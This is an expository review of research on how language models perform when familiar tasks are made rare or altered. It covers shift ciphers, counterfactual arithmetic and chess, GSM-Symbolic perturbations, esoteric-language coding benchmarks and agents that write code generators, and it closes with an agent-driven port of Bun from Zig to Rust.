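GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent English. Given a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning, enciphered with a shift of 12, it produced one about not being ready for the apocalypse. Its accuracy also depended on how likely the hidden message was as a piece of English. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable jumbles of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

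P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right is how well the message fits the cipher text, and the second is how likely the message is in general. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every message except the correct one, so the second makes no difference. A model with imperfect knowledge of the cipher may give some weight to wrong messages. If it rates the fit of the correct message at 0.9 and that of a wrong one at 0.1, but the wrong message is 100 times as likely in ordinary English, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 10, and the wrong message gets a probability of about 92%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave somewhat as if it did this calculation, not that models actually carry it out.

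They found similar gaps in other pairs of tasks.

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a word from the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Use the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words into alphabetical order | 80% | Sort them into reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
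| Translate into Pig Latin, which adds "ay" to words | 39% | Use an invented version that adds "uv" | 13% |

Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing the order was not difficult in itself.

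GPT-4 had to answer most of these questions without working through them step by step. In the follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On five pairs of tasks, the gap between the common and rare versions almost disappeared. For example, o1-preview got 100% of the first-letter acronyms right and 99.9% of the second-letter ones.

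Because scores this high could hide a difference between common and rare versions, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They asked o1 to sort words that all began with *i* and to decode ciphers with less probable messages. It again did better with the common version of both tasks. In the cipher tests, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The model also wrote far more reasoning for rare ciphers and second-letter acronyms than for the common versions, even when it was equally accurate on both. It evidently could carry out the rare procedures, but less reliably or with more reasoning.

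These results are from September 2024, and o1 is now several generations old. McCoy and colleagues suggested then that running code might overcome the remaining limitation, and agents now run code routinely. In a decoding program the shift is a number, so a shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13. Researchers testing models on ciphers today would therefore need to report whether the model could run code, because otherwise readers couldn't tell whether a high score came from the model's own step-by-step decoding or from a short program.

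### Familiar tasks under changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) created what they called counterfactual tasks by changing a rule that people normally take for granted. One was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, you first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 63, where ordinary addition gives 62. The method is the same except that you carry at nine instead of ten.

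A model might fail such a task because it ignored the new rule. For each task, the researchers therefore added an easier question that a model would get right only if it followed the rule. For base 9, for example, they asked which number comes after a given one, such as 30 after 28. The table gives GPT-4's results when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check that GPT-4 understood the new rule |
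|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a Python program returns if lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal after bishops and knights swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows from premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

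The chess result is worse than it looks because half of the openings were legal, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 could always say where the bishops and knights started, but it was barely better than chance at using that information to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the base-9 result either. If GPT-4 applied the rule correctly 90% of the time and each sum needed it twice, it should have got roughly 81% of the sums right.

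A base's rarity seemed to matter more than its closeness to base 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, which are further from 10 than bases 9 and 11 are. Without step-by-step working, GPT-4 got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, compared with 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11.

The changed tasks may also be somewhat harder. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 needs an extra digit and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer. People would also be slower and less accurate in base 9 after a lifetime of counting in tens. The researchers suspected that people could do as well under the new rules given enough time, but didn't test this.

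Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap considerably, raising GPT-4's accuracy to 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. The examples could not have supplied the answers, because there are 5,184 ways to add two two-digit numbers in base 9. GPT-4 must have had some general procedure for addition that it often failed to apply without examples. Wu and colleagues similarly concluded that models can both reason and recite. Models that did better under the usual rules generally also did better under the changed ones, which would be odd if they had only memorised the usual answers.

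These scores are for models from early 2023. The closest later measurements are the o1 results on acronyms and sorting, which suggest that models trained to reason at length lose much less accuracy when a simple rule changes. Those results don't cover cases like the chess task, where a changed starting position affects every later move. The Python task is a mild version of programming in an unfamiliar language, since established languages such as R and MATLAB also number list items from 1.

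### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made a smaller change to school mathematics problems. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates so that a program could replace the names and numbers. In one problem, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and the solver has to work out the number of balls. The method is the same for any numbers, since the solver adds the known toys and subtracts the sum from the total.

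The researchers, most of them at Apple, generated 50 versions of every problem and tested 25 models. The table shows results for five of the models. The last column comes from a separate test in which each problem also contained a remark that should not affect the answer.

| Model | The 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
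| Gemma2-27b | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers lowered the average scores of 22 of the 25 models, though GPT-4o's barely fell. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. A model's score also varied between the 50 sets of problems. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might have raised the scores on the original problems. They also argued that models were matching problems to similar ones in their training data rather than reasoning formally.

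Some of the paper's figures for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are probably errors. Each model comes in a basic version and one trained to follow instructions. The two versions of Gemma-7b differ by 17 points on the original problems, and those of Llama3-8b by 13, but the two versions of each model have the same average on the new problems, to the decimal place.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) points out that chance alone produces wide variation between sets. If Phi-3.5-mini has an 82.1% chance of solving each problem, independently, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 17 points apart, slightly more than the spread Mirzadeh and colleagues found. A student who understood the method but sometimes made arithmetic mistakes would show the same kind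 of variation.

Chance affects the comparison with the original problems too. The average on the new versions comes from 5,000 answers, but the score on the originals comes from only 100. A score of 88% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, so a drop of 6 points could be partly luck. The original statistical test treated the score on the 100 problems as exact. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they disagree with those assumptions and don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main argument.

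The new problems may also have harder sums. In the original toy problem, the total was 62 and there were 14 bouncy balls, but the template uses totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made addition mistakes, and estimated that smaller, more realistic numbers in this template would raise the chance of getting all the arithmetic right from 82.1% to 86.6% for Phi-3.5-mini, but only from 98.2% to 99.0% for Llama3-8b. Phi-3.5-mini's 4.5-point gain is equal to most of its 5.9-point drop on the benchmark, but the estimate covers only one of the 100 templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that arithmetic was not the main cause of the lower scores, because two of their models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

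Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. Their analysis allowed some problems to be harder than others and treated the 50 versions of each problem as related rather than independent. Performance changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models. The researchers also confirmed that the new problems tend to contain larger numbers than the originals. When they controlled for this, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases.

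With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points would be hard to detect in a single model, so a non-significant result does not rule one out. Scores fell for 22 of 25 models, which also suggests a drop, but this is weaker evidence than 22 separate experiments would be because every model answered the same problems. If the original problems happened to have easy numbers, all the models would do worse on the new versions. The evidence supports a modest drop for some small models, partly due to harder arithmetic. It gives little support to a general claim about language models, especially since GPT-4o and o1-mini showed at most a very small drop.

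### Sensitivity to wording

The wording of the prompt around the problem also made a difference. For the eight models with significant changes, Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solved examples at the start of the prompt in four ways, two using ordinary language and two asking for a short program. For five of the eight models, the difference between original and new problems was no longer significant with any of the four prompts, so the drop in those models can't be a fixed property of their mathematical ability.

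*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* by Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) introduces a method for measuring how much a task description has to change before a model's program goes wrong. The method generates many variants of a description and tests them in order of their distance from the original until one fails. Models were more sensitive to wording when the task was complex or involved an advanced topic, such as running several processes at once. Success on a task with rare wording may therefore depend on how hard the task already is. The experiments used Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B, which are all old models, so the method is more relevant now than the scores.

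### Problems that look alike but need different solutions

A small change to a problem's text can also change how it must be solved. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes two kinds of small change to problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Simple changes leave the original solution method intact, while hard changes mean that it no longer works.

For example, to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3, you divide 100 by 3 and round down to get 33. Replacing 3 with 7 is a simple change, because the same method gives the answer, 14. Asking how many are divisible by 3 or 5 is a hard change, because adding the two counts, 33 and 20, includes the six numbers divisible by both twice. Subtracting those six gives 47. A model that has learned to divide and round down for any question worded this way can answer the first two versions correctly and fail the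 third.

Hard changes test for a shortcut that new numbers would not reveal. But *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes in its account of the benchmark that they usually make the problem harder too. A lower score alone therefore does not show that a model used the old method. The wrong answers are more informative. An answer of 53 to the last question comes from adding the two counts without accounting for the overlap, while an answer of 33 may be a response to the original question.

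AI systems earned full marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, which shows that they can find suitable methods for hard new problems. But olympiad problems are not designed to mislead solvers by closely resembling famous ones, so the olympiad is only a partial substitute for this test.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, found a similar weakness with a much easier problem. Given the number of Alice's brothers and sisters, the models had to say how many sisters one of her brothers has. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters, including Alice. People find the problem easy, but the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, often failed despite high scores on standard benchmarks. The researchers also tested the models on control problems with a similar form, and the results ruled out trouble with reading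 the sentences or numbers as the cause.

The puzzle's words and arithmetic are very familiar, so counting how often they occur would not have predicted the failure. But one puzzle is too little evidence to show whether the models had trouble with unusual questions in general or with this step, in which the solver has to look at the family from the brother's point of view. The models are also out of date, and because the puzzle has been public since 2024, a convincing rerun would need new problems with the same hidden step.

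### Irrelevant remarks

The largest drops in GSM-Symbolic came from adding an irrelevant remark to the problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five and answered 185. Across the whole test, GPT-4o's accuracy was almost 32 percentage points lower than on the same kind of problem without the remark, and o1-preview's was about 15 points lower.

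Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that models turn phrases into arithmetic without understanding them. Another explanation is that the models were being helpful. Almost every number in a school problem is there for a reason, so a reader might assume that the number of small kiwis is too. If so, the test measures how a reader judges relevance more than whether the reader can reason. The remarks are also unusual, so the test doesn't separate the effect of a rare form from that of a misleading one.

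*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reran the test in March 2026 to try to separate ambiguous remarks from irrelevant ones. Apple had not released the original problems with remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable new ones. GPT-5.5 judged whether each remark could reasonably affect the answer and accepted 117, or about 12%, as irrelevant. One accepted remark mentioned a discount for customers who bought more items than the problem involved. A rejected one said that some baskets in a basketball game had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three.

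On the unfiltered problems, the drop was almost the same as in the original study. On the 117 filtered ones, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 0 to 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o had done badly in 2024, and the rerun used a version from that year, so its recovery can't be due to progress in AI. The recovery suggests that many of the original remarks were ambiguous, though nobody outside Apple can check this without the original data.

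The filter may have removed problems that the models would have failed, because a language model ran it and language models may tend to be misled by the same remarks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, which also judged the remarks, often disagreed about which ones were irrelevant, and one accepted three times as many as the other. The drop was still close to zero with either selection. A sample of 117 could also miss a real drop of a few points.

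An older result also suggests that ambiguity is not the whole explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed two small models eight solved problems, each containing an irrelevant remark that the correct solution ignored. These examples should have made the convention clear, but Llama3-8b did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Nobody has reported the same experiment on the stronger models in the 2026 rerun. Those models no longer show the large drop on problems with clearly irrelevant remarks, but they still show it on the unfiltered set. Having people answer the unfiltered problems too would show how many of the remaining errors a careful human reader would also make.

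## Programming in languages with little training data

The same programming problem can be set in different languages. For example, finding the largest number in a list takes the same steps in Python, which is very common in public code, as in a language that only a few hobbyists use. If a model solves the problem in one language but not the other, it can evidently produce the steps, so the language must be causing the failure. The cause may be that the training data contained little of that language or that the language is awkward to write.

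### The same problems in five esoteric languages

For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems and asked models to solve them in five esoteric programming languages, which people invent as jokes, puzzles or experiments. The problems come in four difficulty tiers of 20. One of the easy problems asks for the sum of two whole numbers, and one of the hardest asks for the longest increasing sequence that can be made by picking numbers from a list without reordering them. A program must produce exactly the right output on six tests.

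| Language | How its programs work | Tagged GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change numbers in a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid, and arrows steer the program across it | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | There are no variables, only functions applied to functions | 25 | 1.2% |
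| Shakespeare | Programs are plays whose dialogue does the arithmetic | 11 | 2.5% |

In May 2026, Python had about 340 times as many tagged projects as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. Tagging is optional, so the true number of projects is higher for every language. The paper's first version used search counts instead, which gave a ratio of between 1,000 and 100,000.

Brainfuck gives an idea of how strange these languages are. Each memory cell holds a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` add or subtract 1, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one. Brackets repeat whatever is between them until the current cell is zero. This Python program reads two digits typed together, such as 34, and prints their sum:

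```
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

This Brainfuck program does the same, as long as the sum is below 10:

```
,>,[-<+>]++++++[-<-------->]<.
```

Computers store digits as character codes, 51 for 3 and 52 for 4. The first three commands read the two codes into neighbouring cells, and `[-<+>]` adds the second to the first, one unit at a time, giving 103. The next part subtracts 8 six times, which leaves 55, the code for 7, and the last two commands print it. The benchmark's own addition problem is much harder to solve in Brainfuck because its tests include "-3 10" and "999 1", so the program has to handle minus signs, spaces and numbers that don't fit in one cell.

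The revised paper names five models: GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting (xhigh), o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. In both Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems, and Qwen and Kimi solved 79. For each problem in an esoteric language, the models received roughly 80 to 140 lines of documentation. Sharma and Chopra tried five prompting strategies. The simplest gave the model one attempt, and the second added three solved examples to the prompt. The other three ran the model's program on the tests and allowed up to five revisions. One returned the test results directly, one added a second model that explained the errors in words, and one began with a plan in pseudocode.

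Returning the test results directly worked best. GPT-5.4 then solved 17 of the 400 combinations of problem and language, including 9 of the 20 easy problems in Befunge-98 and 5 of the 20 in Brainfuck. No model solved any problem above the easy tier in any of the five languages. Extra attempts without feedback hardly helped. On Befunge-98, GPT-5.4's pass@1 was 5.0% and its pass@8 was 8.8%.

The models failed in different ways in different languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid programs, but many gave wrong answers. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs contained errors that stopped them from starting. Models asked for Whitespace often wrote visible characters even when told not to. Sharma and Chopra checked whether the models' tokenisers, which split text into tokens, caused this, and found that the tokenisers could reproduce a correct Whitespace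 program exactly.

### Doubts about the first scores

It is unclear which models produced some of these scores. The first version of Sharma and Chopra's paper, from March 2026, lists GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking where the revision lists newer models, and the revision describes different sampling settings. But the two versions report identical main scores for a single attempt, with and without solved examples, for every model and language. All of GPT's scores with feedback are also identical. Newer models would be very unlikely to match so many old scores exactly, so the GPT-5.4 figures may come from GPT-5.2.

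The result on solved examples is also doubtful. Sharma and Chopra report that examples raised accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points on average and conclude that models can't learn such a language from a prompt. But all the examples listed in the revision come from the 80 test problems, so a model could have scored 3.8% by copying the three programs in its prompt. Yet no model solved any problem in Whitespace, and only one solved any in Unlambda. Either the models failed to copy the programs, or the experiment differed from the description.

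The first version compared the esoteric scores with the 85% to 95% that models achieve on other coding benchmarks. The revision makes a better comparison by using the same 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. An early test of agents suggested that models could score higher than they did with prompting alone. According to the *EsoLang-Bench* website, OpenAI's Codex agent scored 13.8% on Brainfuck, or 11 of the 80 problems.

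### Agents that can run their own programs

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six agents on the problems. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one language in a single session. It could edit files and run programs without limit, and it could submit up to three times per problem. It never saw the inputs or expected outputs of the six hidden tests. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the software that runs its programs, was too slow.

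| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% | 73.3% |
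| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 76.8% |

The six agents' scores are within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to public Python projects, but differ by up to 88 points on the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 does better than Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-bench Verified and worse than both on the esoteric languages. A buyer would learn very little from the SWE-bench scores about how well each agent would handle a company's private programming language.

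Chance explains little of this. The researchers ran every session three times, and no agent's score in a language varied by more than 2 problems out of 80. They also reran the two strongest agents in a different harness on Brainfuck and Befunge-98, and each solved only one or two fewer problems. Training on the benchmark is also an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, five days before the first paper's date.

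If the earlier scores are GPT-5.4's, its scores on these four languages rose from between 0% and 11% to nearly 100% in a few months. Several conditions had changed. The agent could run its programs without limit instead of revising them five times, and it could write scripts in other languages. Its files stayed in place between problems, so work on one could help with the next. The language guide also included ready-made patterns, such as how to copy a number from one Brainfuck cell to another. The new test was harder in one respect, because the agent had to make up its own tests, while the earlier feedback had shown the model the actual test inputs and correct outputs.

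These conditions did not help every model. Kimi K2.5 went from 0 to 25 problems in Whitespace, but gained no more than four in any of the other three languages. (The model may not be K2.5, because the follow-up's settings list it as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of the model in the first paper.) Sharma and colleagues also varied the limit on test runs per problem, from three to unlimited, on Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Opus improved in both languages as the limit rose. Haiku stayed near the bottom at every limit, so its problem was using the feedback rather than getting too little of it.

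### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that printed Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code, rather than writing in those languages directly. They used this technique, known as metaprogramming, without any suggestion of it in their instructions.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck solutions by hand. The fourth problem was to add two whole numbers, and Opus's handwritten 1,884-character program failed. Opus then wrote a small Python library that tracked the pointer, named memory cells and stored each number as a sign followed by separate decimal digits. It used this library to generate a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests, and kept using the library for later problems.

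A generator helps because it keeps track of cell positions. Suppose a program needs an extra cell between its third and fourth. In handwritten Brainfuck, every movement across that gap is now one step short, and the programmer has to find and correct each one. In the Python version, the programmer changes the list of cells and the generator recalculates the movements.

Sharma and colleagues banned generators to find out how much the agents depended on them. In Brainfuck, the number of problems Opus solved fell from 64 to 27, and the number GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29. Scores also dropped sharply in Befunge-98. But to enforce the ban, the researchers also removed access to the command line, which agents can use for other work, such as running a program on many inputs at once. Some of the drop may therefore have come from worse testing.

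Even when banned from using a generator, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with 5 in the earlier study. Those 24 additional problems, out of the 74 it gained in total between the two studies, are better evidence than the other 50 that a model can learn to write in the unfamiliar language itself.

The evidence about Whitespace is contradictory. Sharma and colleagues state on their project page that the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare, which the agents already solved without building a generator. In an appendix to the paper, however, they describe Opus building an 84-line Whitespace generator before its first problem. They explain elsewhere that Whitespace programs have to come from a script because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt them. The perfect Whitespace scores are therefore weak evidence that the agents could write the language directly.

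Generators written in languages other than Python also worked. When the researchers specified the generator's language, Opus solved 64 Brainfuck problems with Python, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust. GPT-5.4 solved 79, 77 and 79, respectively.

It is debatable whether this counts as adapting to an unfamiliar language or returning to a familiar one. Most of the code the agent writes is Python, and it uses the same method as a compiler, which translates a convenient language into one that a machine can run. Public Brainfuck projects may well include similar generators. On the second view, the agent has turned a problem far from its training data into one close to it, and its score is mainly evidence of skill in Python.

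But writing a working generator requires understanding the target language. The programmer has to work out which commands copy a number without destroying it, or how to carry a digit when each cell stops at 255, and Python does not help with this. Human programmers also prefer to write a translator once rather than type thousands of characters by hand, which is error-prone. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues regard the behaviour as adaptation.

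In the logs of a separate Brainfuck session with looser rules, Opus had to find the lowest common multiple of two numbers. It already had code for multiplication and for the greatest common divisor, so it planned to combine them using the textbook formula, dividing before multiplying to keep the numbers small. When it had trouble with the memory layout, it switched to a simpler division method, repeated subtraction. Opus was recombining known methods, but it needed some understanding of Brainfuck to choose a combination that would work in the language.

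### Written advice and working code

Weaker agents may fail because they don't think of writing a generator, or because they can't build one. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them two kinds of help. The first was a page or two of advice, drawn from Opus's session, to treat Python as a compiler, plan the use of memory cells and fix the generator instead of its output. The second added a small collection of working code and notes, without solutions to any of the 80 problems. The table shows how many problems the agents solved.

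| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made almost no difference, so having the idea was not enough. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the tools once they had them, but hadn't managed to build them. In Brainfuck, the tools handled decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, which most of the problems need and which are the hardest parts to get right. An agent with these tools still has to solve each problem, but it can write code much closer to ordinary Python.

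That explanation doesn't apply to Befunge-98. The only code supplied for it was a simulator that ran Befunge programs, and the agents already had an interpreter. Sharma and colleagues don't establish why adding the simulator raised the number of problems GPT-5.4 mini solved from 15 to 64. A simulator written in Python is easy to modify, so the agent may have used it to watch a program's internal state or to try many versions quickly.

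### Are the languages simply hard?

One objection is that esoteric languages are hard by design, so a low score might reflect that difficulty and have little to do with training data. Brainfuck's inventor, for example, wanted the smallest possible compiler and made no attempt to help the programmer.

Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't produce such a collapse. AI systems have solved olympiad problems and improved on mathematical results that had stood for decades. Models also remain accurate in languages like Rust, which have less public code than Python but far more than Brainfuck. When researchers tested models on recognising convex functions, performance fell gradually as the functions became more deeply nested, from nearly perfect at 2 levels to a score of about 0.2 at 100.

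The reply answers a slightly different objection. The olympiad results show that models can find difficult ideas, but the ideas in this benchmark are easy, as the Python scores confirm. The difficulty is expressing them with so few tools, which a proof in ordinary mathematical language doesn't test. Rust is a closer comparison, but its designers meant it for everyday work, so Rust and Brainfuck differ in convenience as well as in the amount of public code.

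The project counts don't support a simple explanation based on scarcity either. Across the five languages, the rank correlation between number of projects and best score in the first study is only 0.1. With five languages that is weak evidence, but the agents' scores also don't fit that explanation. Sharma and colleagues estimate that Brainfuck files are about ten times as common in public code as Whitespace files. Yet all six agents got their highest or joint-highest score in Whitespace, and five of the six got their lowest or joint-lowest in Brainfuck.

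A likely reason is that Whitespace has single instructions for reading, multiplying and printing whole numbers, while Brainfuck has none of these. Once a script handles the invisible characters, Whitespace therefore resembles an ordinary low-level language. For agents that can run code, a language's difficulty seems to matter more than its rarity, at least among rare languages.

Scarce training data may still explain part of the earlier failures. One of the researchers solved most of the problems in all five languages, using an interpreter and the same documentation as the models. This shows that the documentation contains enough information to solve those problems, but not how long a typical programmer would need. Sharma and Chopra make no claim about human performance. They also accept that proving scarcity is the cause would take a controlled experiment that varies how much of an artificial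 language a model trains on while keeping the language's complexity the same.

The shift ciphers described earlier came closer to that standard, because a rare shift is no harder to decode than a common one. No pair of programming languages in these two studies is as closely matched in difficulty.

### Languages that are new, random or merely uncommon

A language that is uncommon but convenient would be a better test of how scarce training data affects success rates. OCaml and Haskell are practical languages with much less public code than Java, and GPT-4o's success rates in them were low in the comparison described earlier, even on tasks from before its training cutoff. But that model is old, and both languages encourage a style of programming that many people find difficult at first. A recent general-purpose language such as Cangjie, which Huawei introduced in 2024, avoids some of these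 problems, and little code in it can have existed before its release.

A model has to learn a new language from its documentation. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on four lesser-known languages, Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815, and compared ordinary prompting with agentic coding tools. Good documentation changes what the test measures. A model given a full list of commands, with an example of each, has to apply stated rules, which is easier than discovering them by experiment. It may still lack what practice provides, such as familiarity with common mistakes.

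Randomly generated languages are a stricter test, because nobody can have written anything in them before. A simple one might have two rules: S can become aSb, or S can become c. Starting from S, these rules produce c, acb and aacbb, but never aacb. A computer can generate thousands of such rule sets, check every answer automatically and lengthen the rules by set amounts. If success falls as the rules get longer, past exposure to that particular language isn't the reason. The format is still familiar, though, because rules like these appear in computer-science textbooks. Such tests also measure the ability to follow rules more than the ability to design a working program.

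As success rates approach 100%, the amount of computation needed to reach them becomes more informative. OpenAI's o1 wrote more reasoning for rare ciphers even where it was as accurate as on common ones, and an agent might similarly need more tokens and test runs for the same task in OCaml or Rust than in Python. In the esoteric languages, Sharma and colleagues found that the computation needed also depends on how early an agent finds a good method. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with roughly half as many output tokens as Sonnet, because later problems took few tokens once it had reusable code.

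Models newer than GPT-5.4 have almost no room to improve on these four languages when they work as agents. The problems, tests and solutions are now public, so future models may train on them. Sharma and Chopra planned a first update for 1 November 2026, with at least 40 new private problems. They also planned a separate private test that uses obscure or newly created languages.

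## Software work with and without an existing solution to follow

The problems in esoteric languages were short exercises that the models could already solve in Python. Most practical software is much larger, and programmers differ in how much existing work they can use as a guide. Some have a complete working program and only need to translate it into another language. Others write a familiar kind of program from scratch, guided by textbooks and public code. Programmers at a company may have to follow its unpublished conventions. A few programmers work on designs with no close precedent.

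Researchers have measured success rates for only part of this range. Much of the evidence about large projects comes from case studies, in which one team describes one project. A case study can show that a project is possible, but not how often similar projects succeed. Many of these teams also work for companies that sell coding agents, and such companies have little reason to publish their failures.

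### Translating a program that already works

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, was originally written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Memory mistakes kept causing crashes, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. One engineer supervised up to 64 agents at a time, and the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

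Before the agents wrote any Rust, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to which Rust pattern should replace each Zig pattern. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each translation, and two others looked for mistakes in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. None of the code worked at this stage. The agents then fixed the compiler errors, followed by the failing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

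The existing program helped in two ways. First, it specified what the new program should do. Written specifications leave gaps that somebody has to fill, but a working program already does something with every input, including rare cases that nobody documented. Danjou describes a smaller port in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* and draws the same distinction, that a port expresses old decisions in a new language while a fresh design requires people to make those decisions again.

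Second, the existing program made it possible to check the new one. A faithful port gives the same output as the original for every input. Testers can't try every input, but they can run both programs on as many as they like and compare the outputs, without working out any correct answers by hand. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. On one operating system, they made almost 1.4 million separate checks. The port passed the whole suite on all six target platforms before Sumner merged it, and the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

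Even so, users and developers later found 19 things the port had broken. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Bun's Zig code always ran the whole line, but Rust leaves the equivalent line out of finished releases, so the file was never added. These mistakes resemble those made on the altered mathematics problems, where nearly identical wording calls for a different method.

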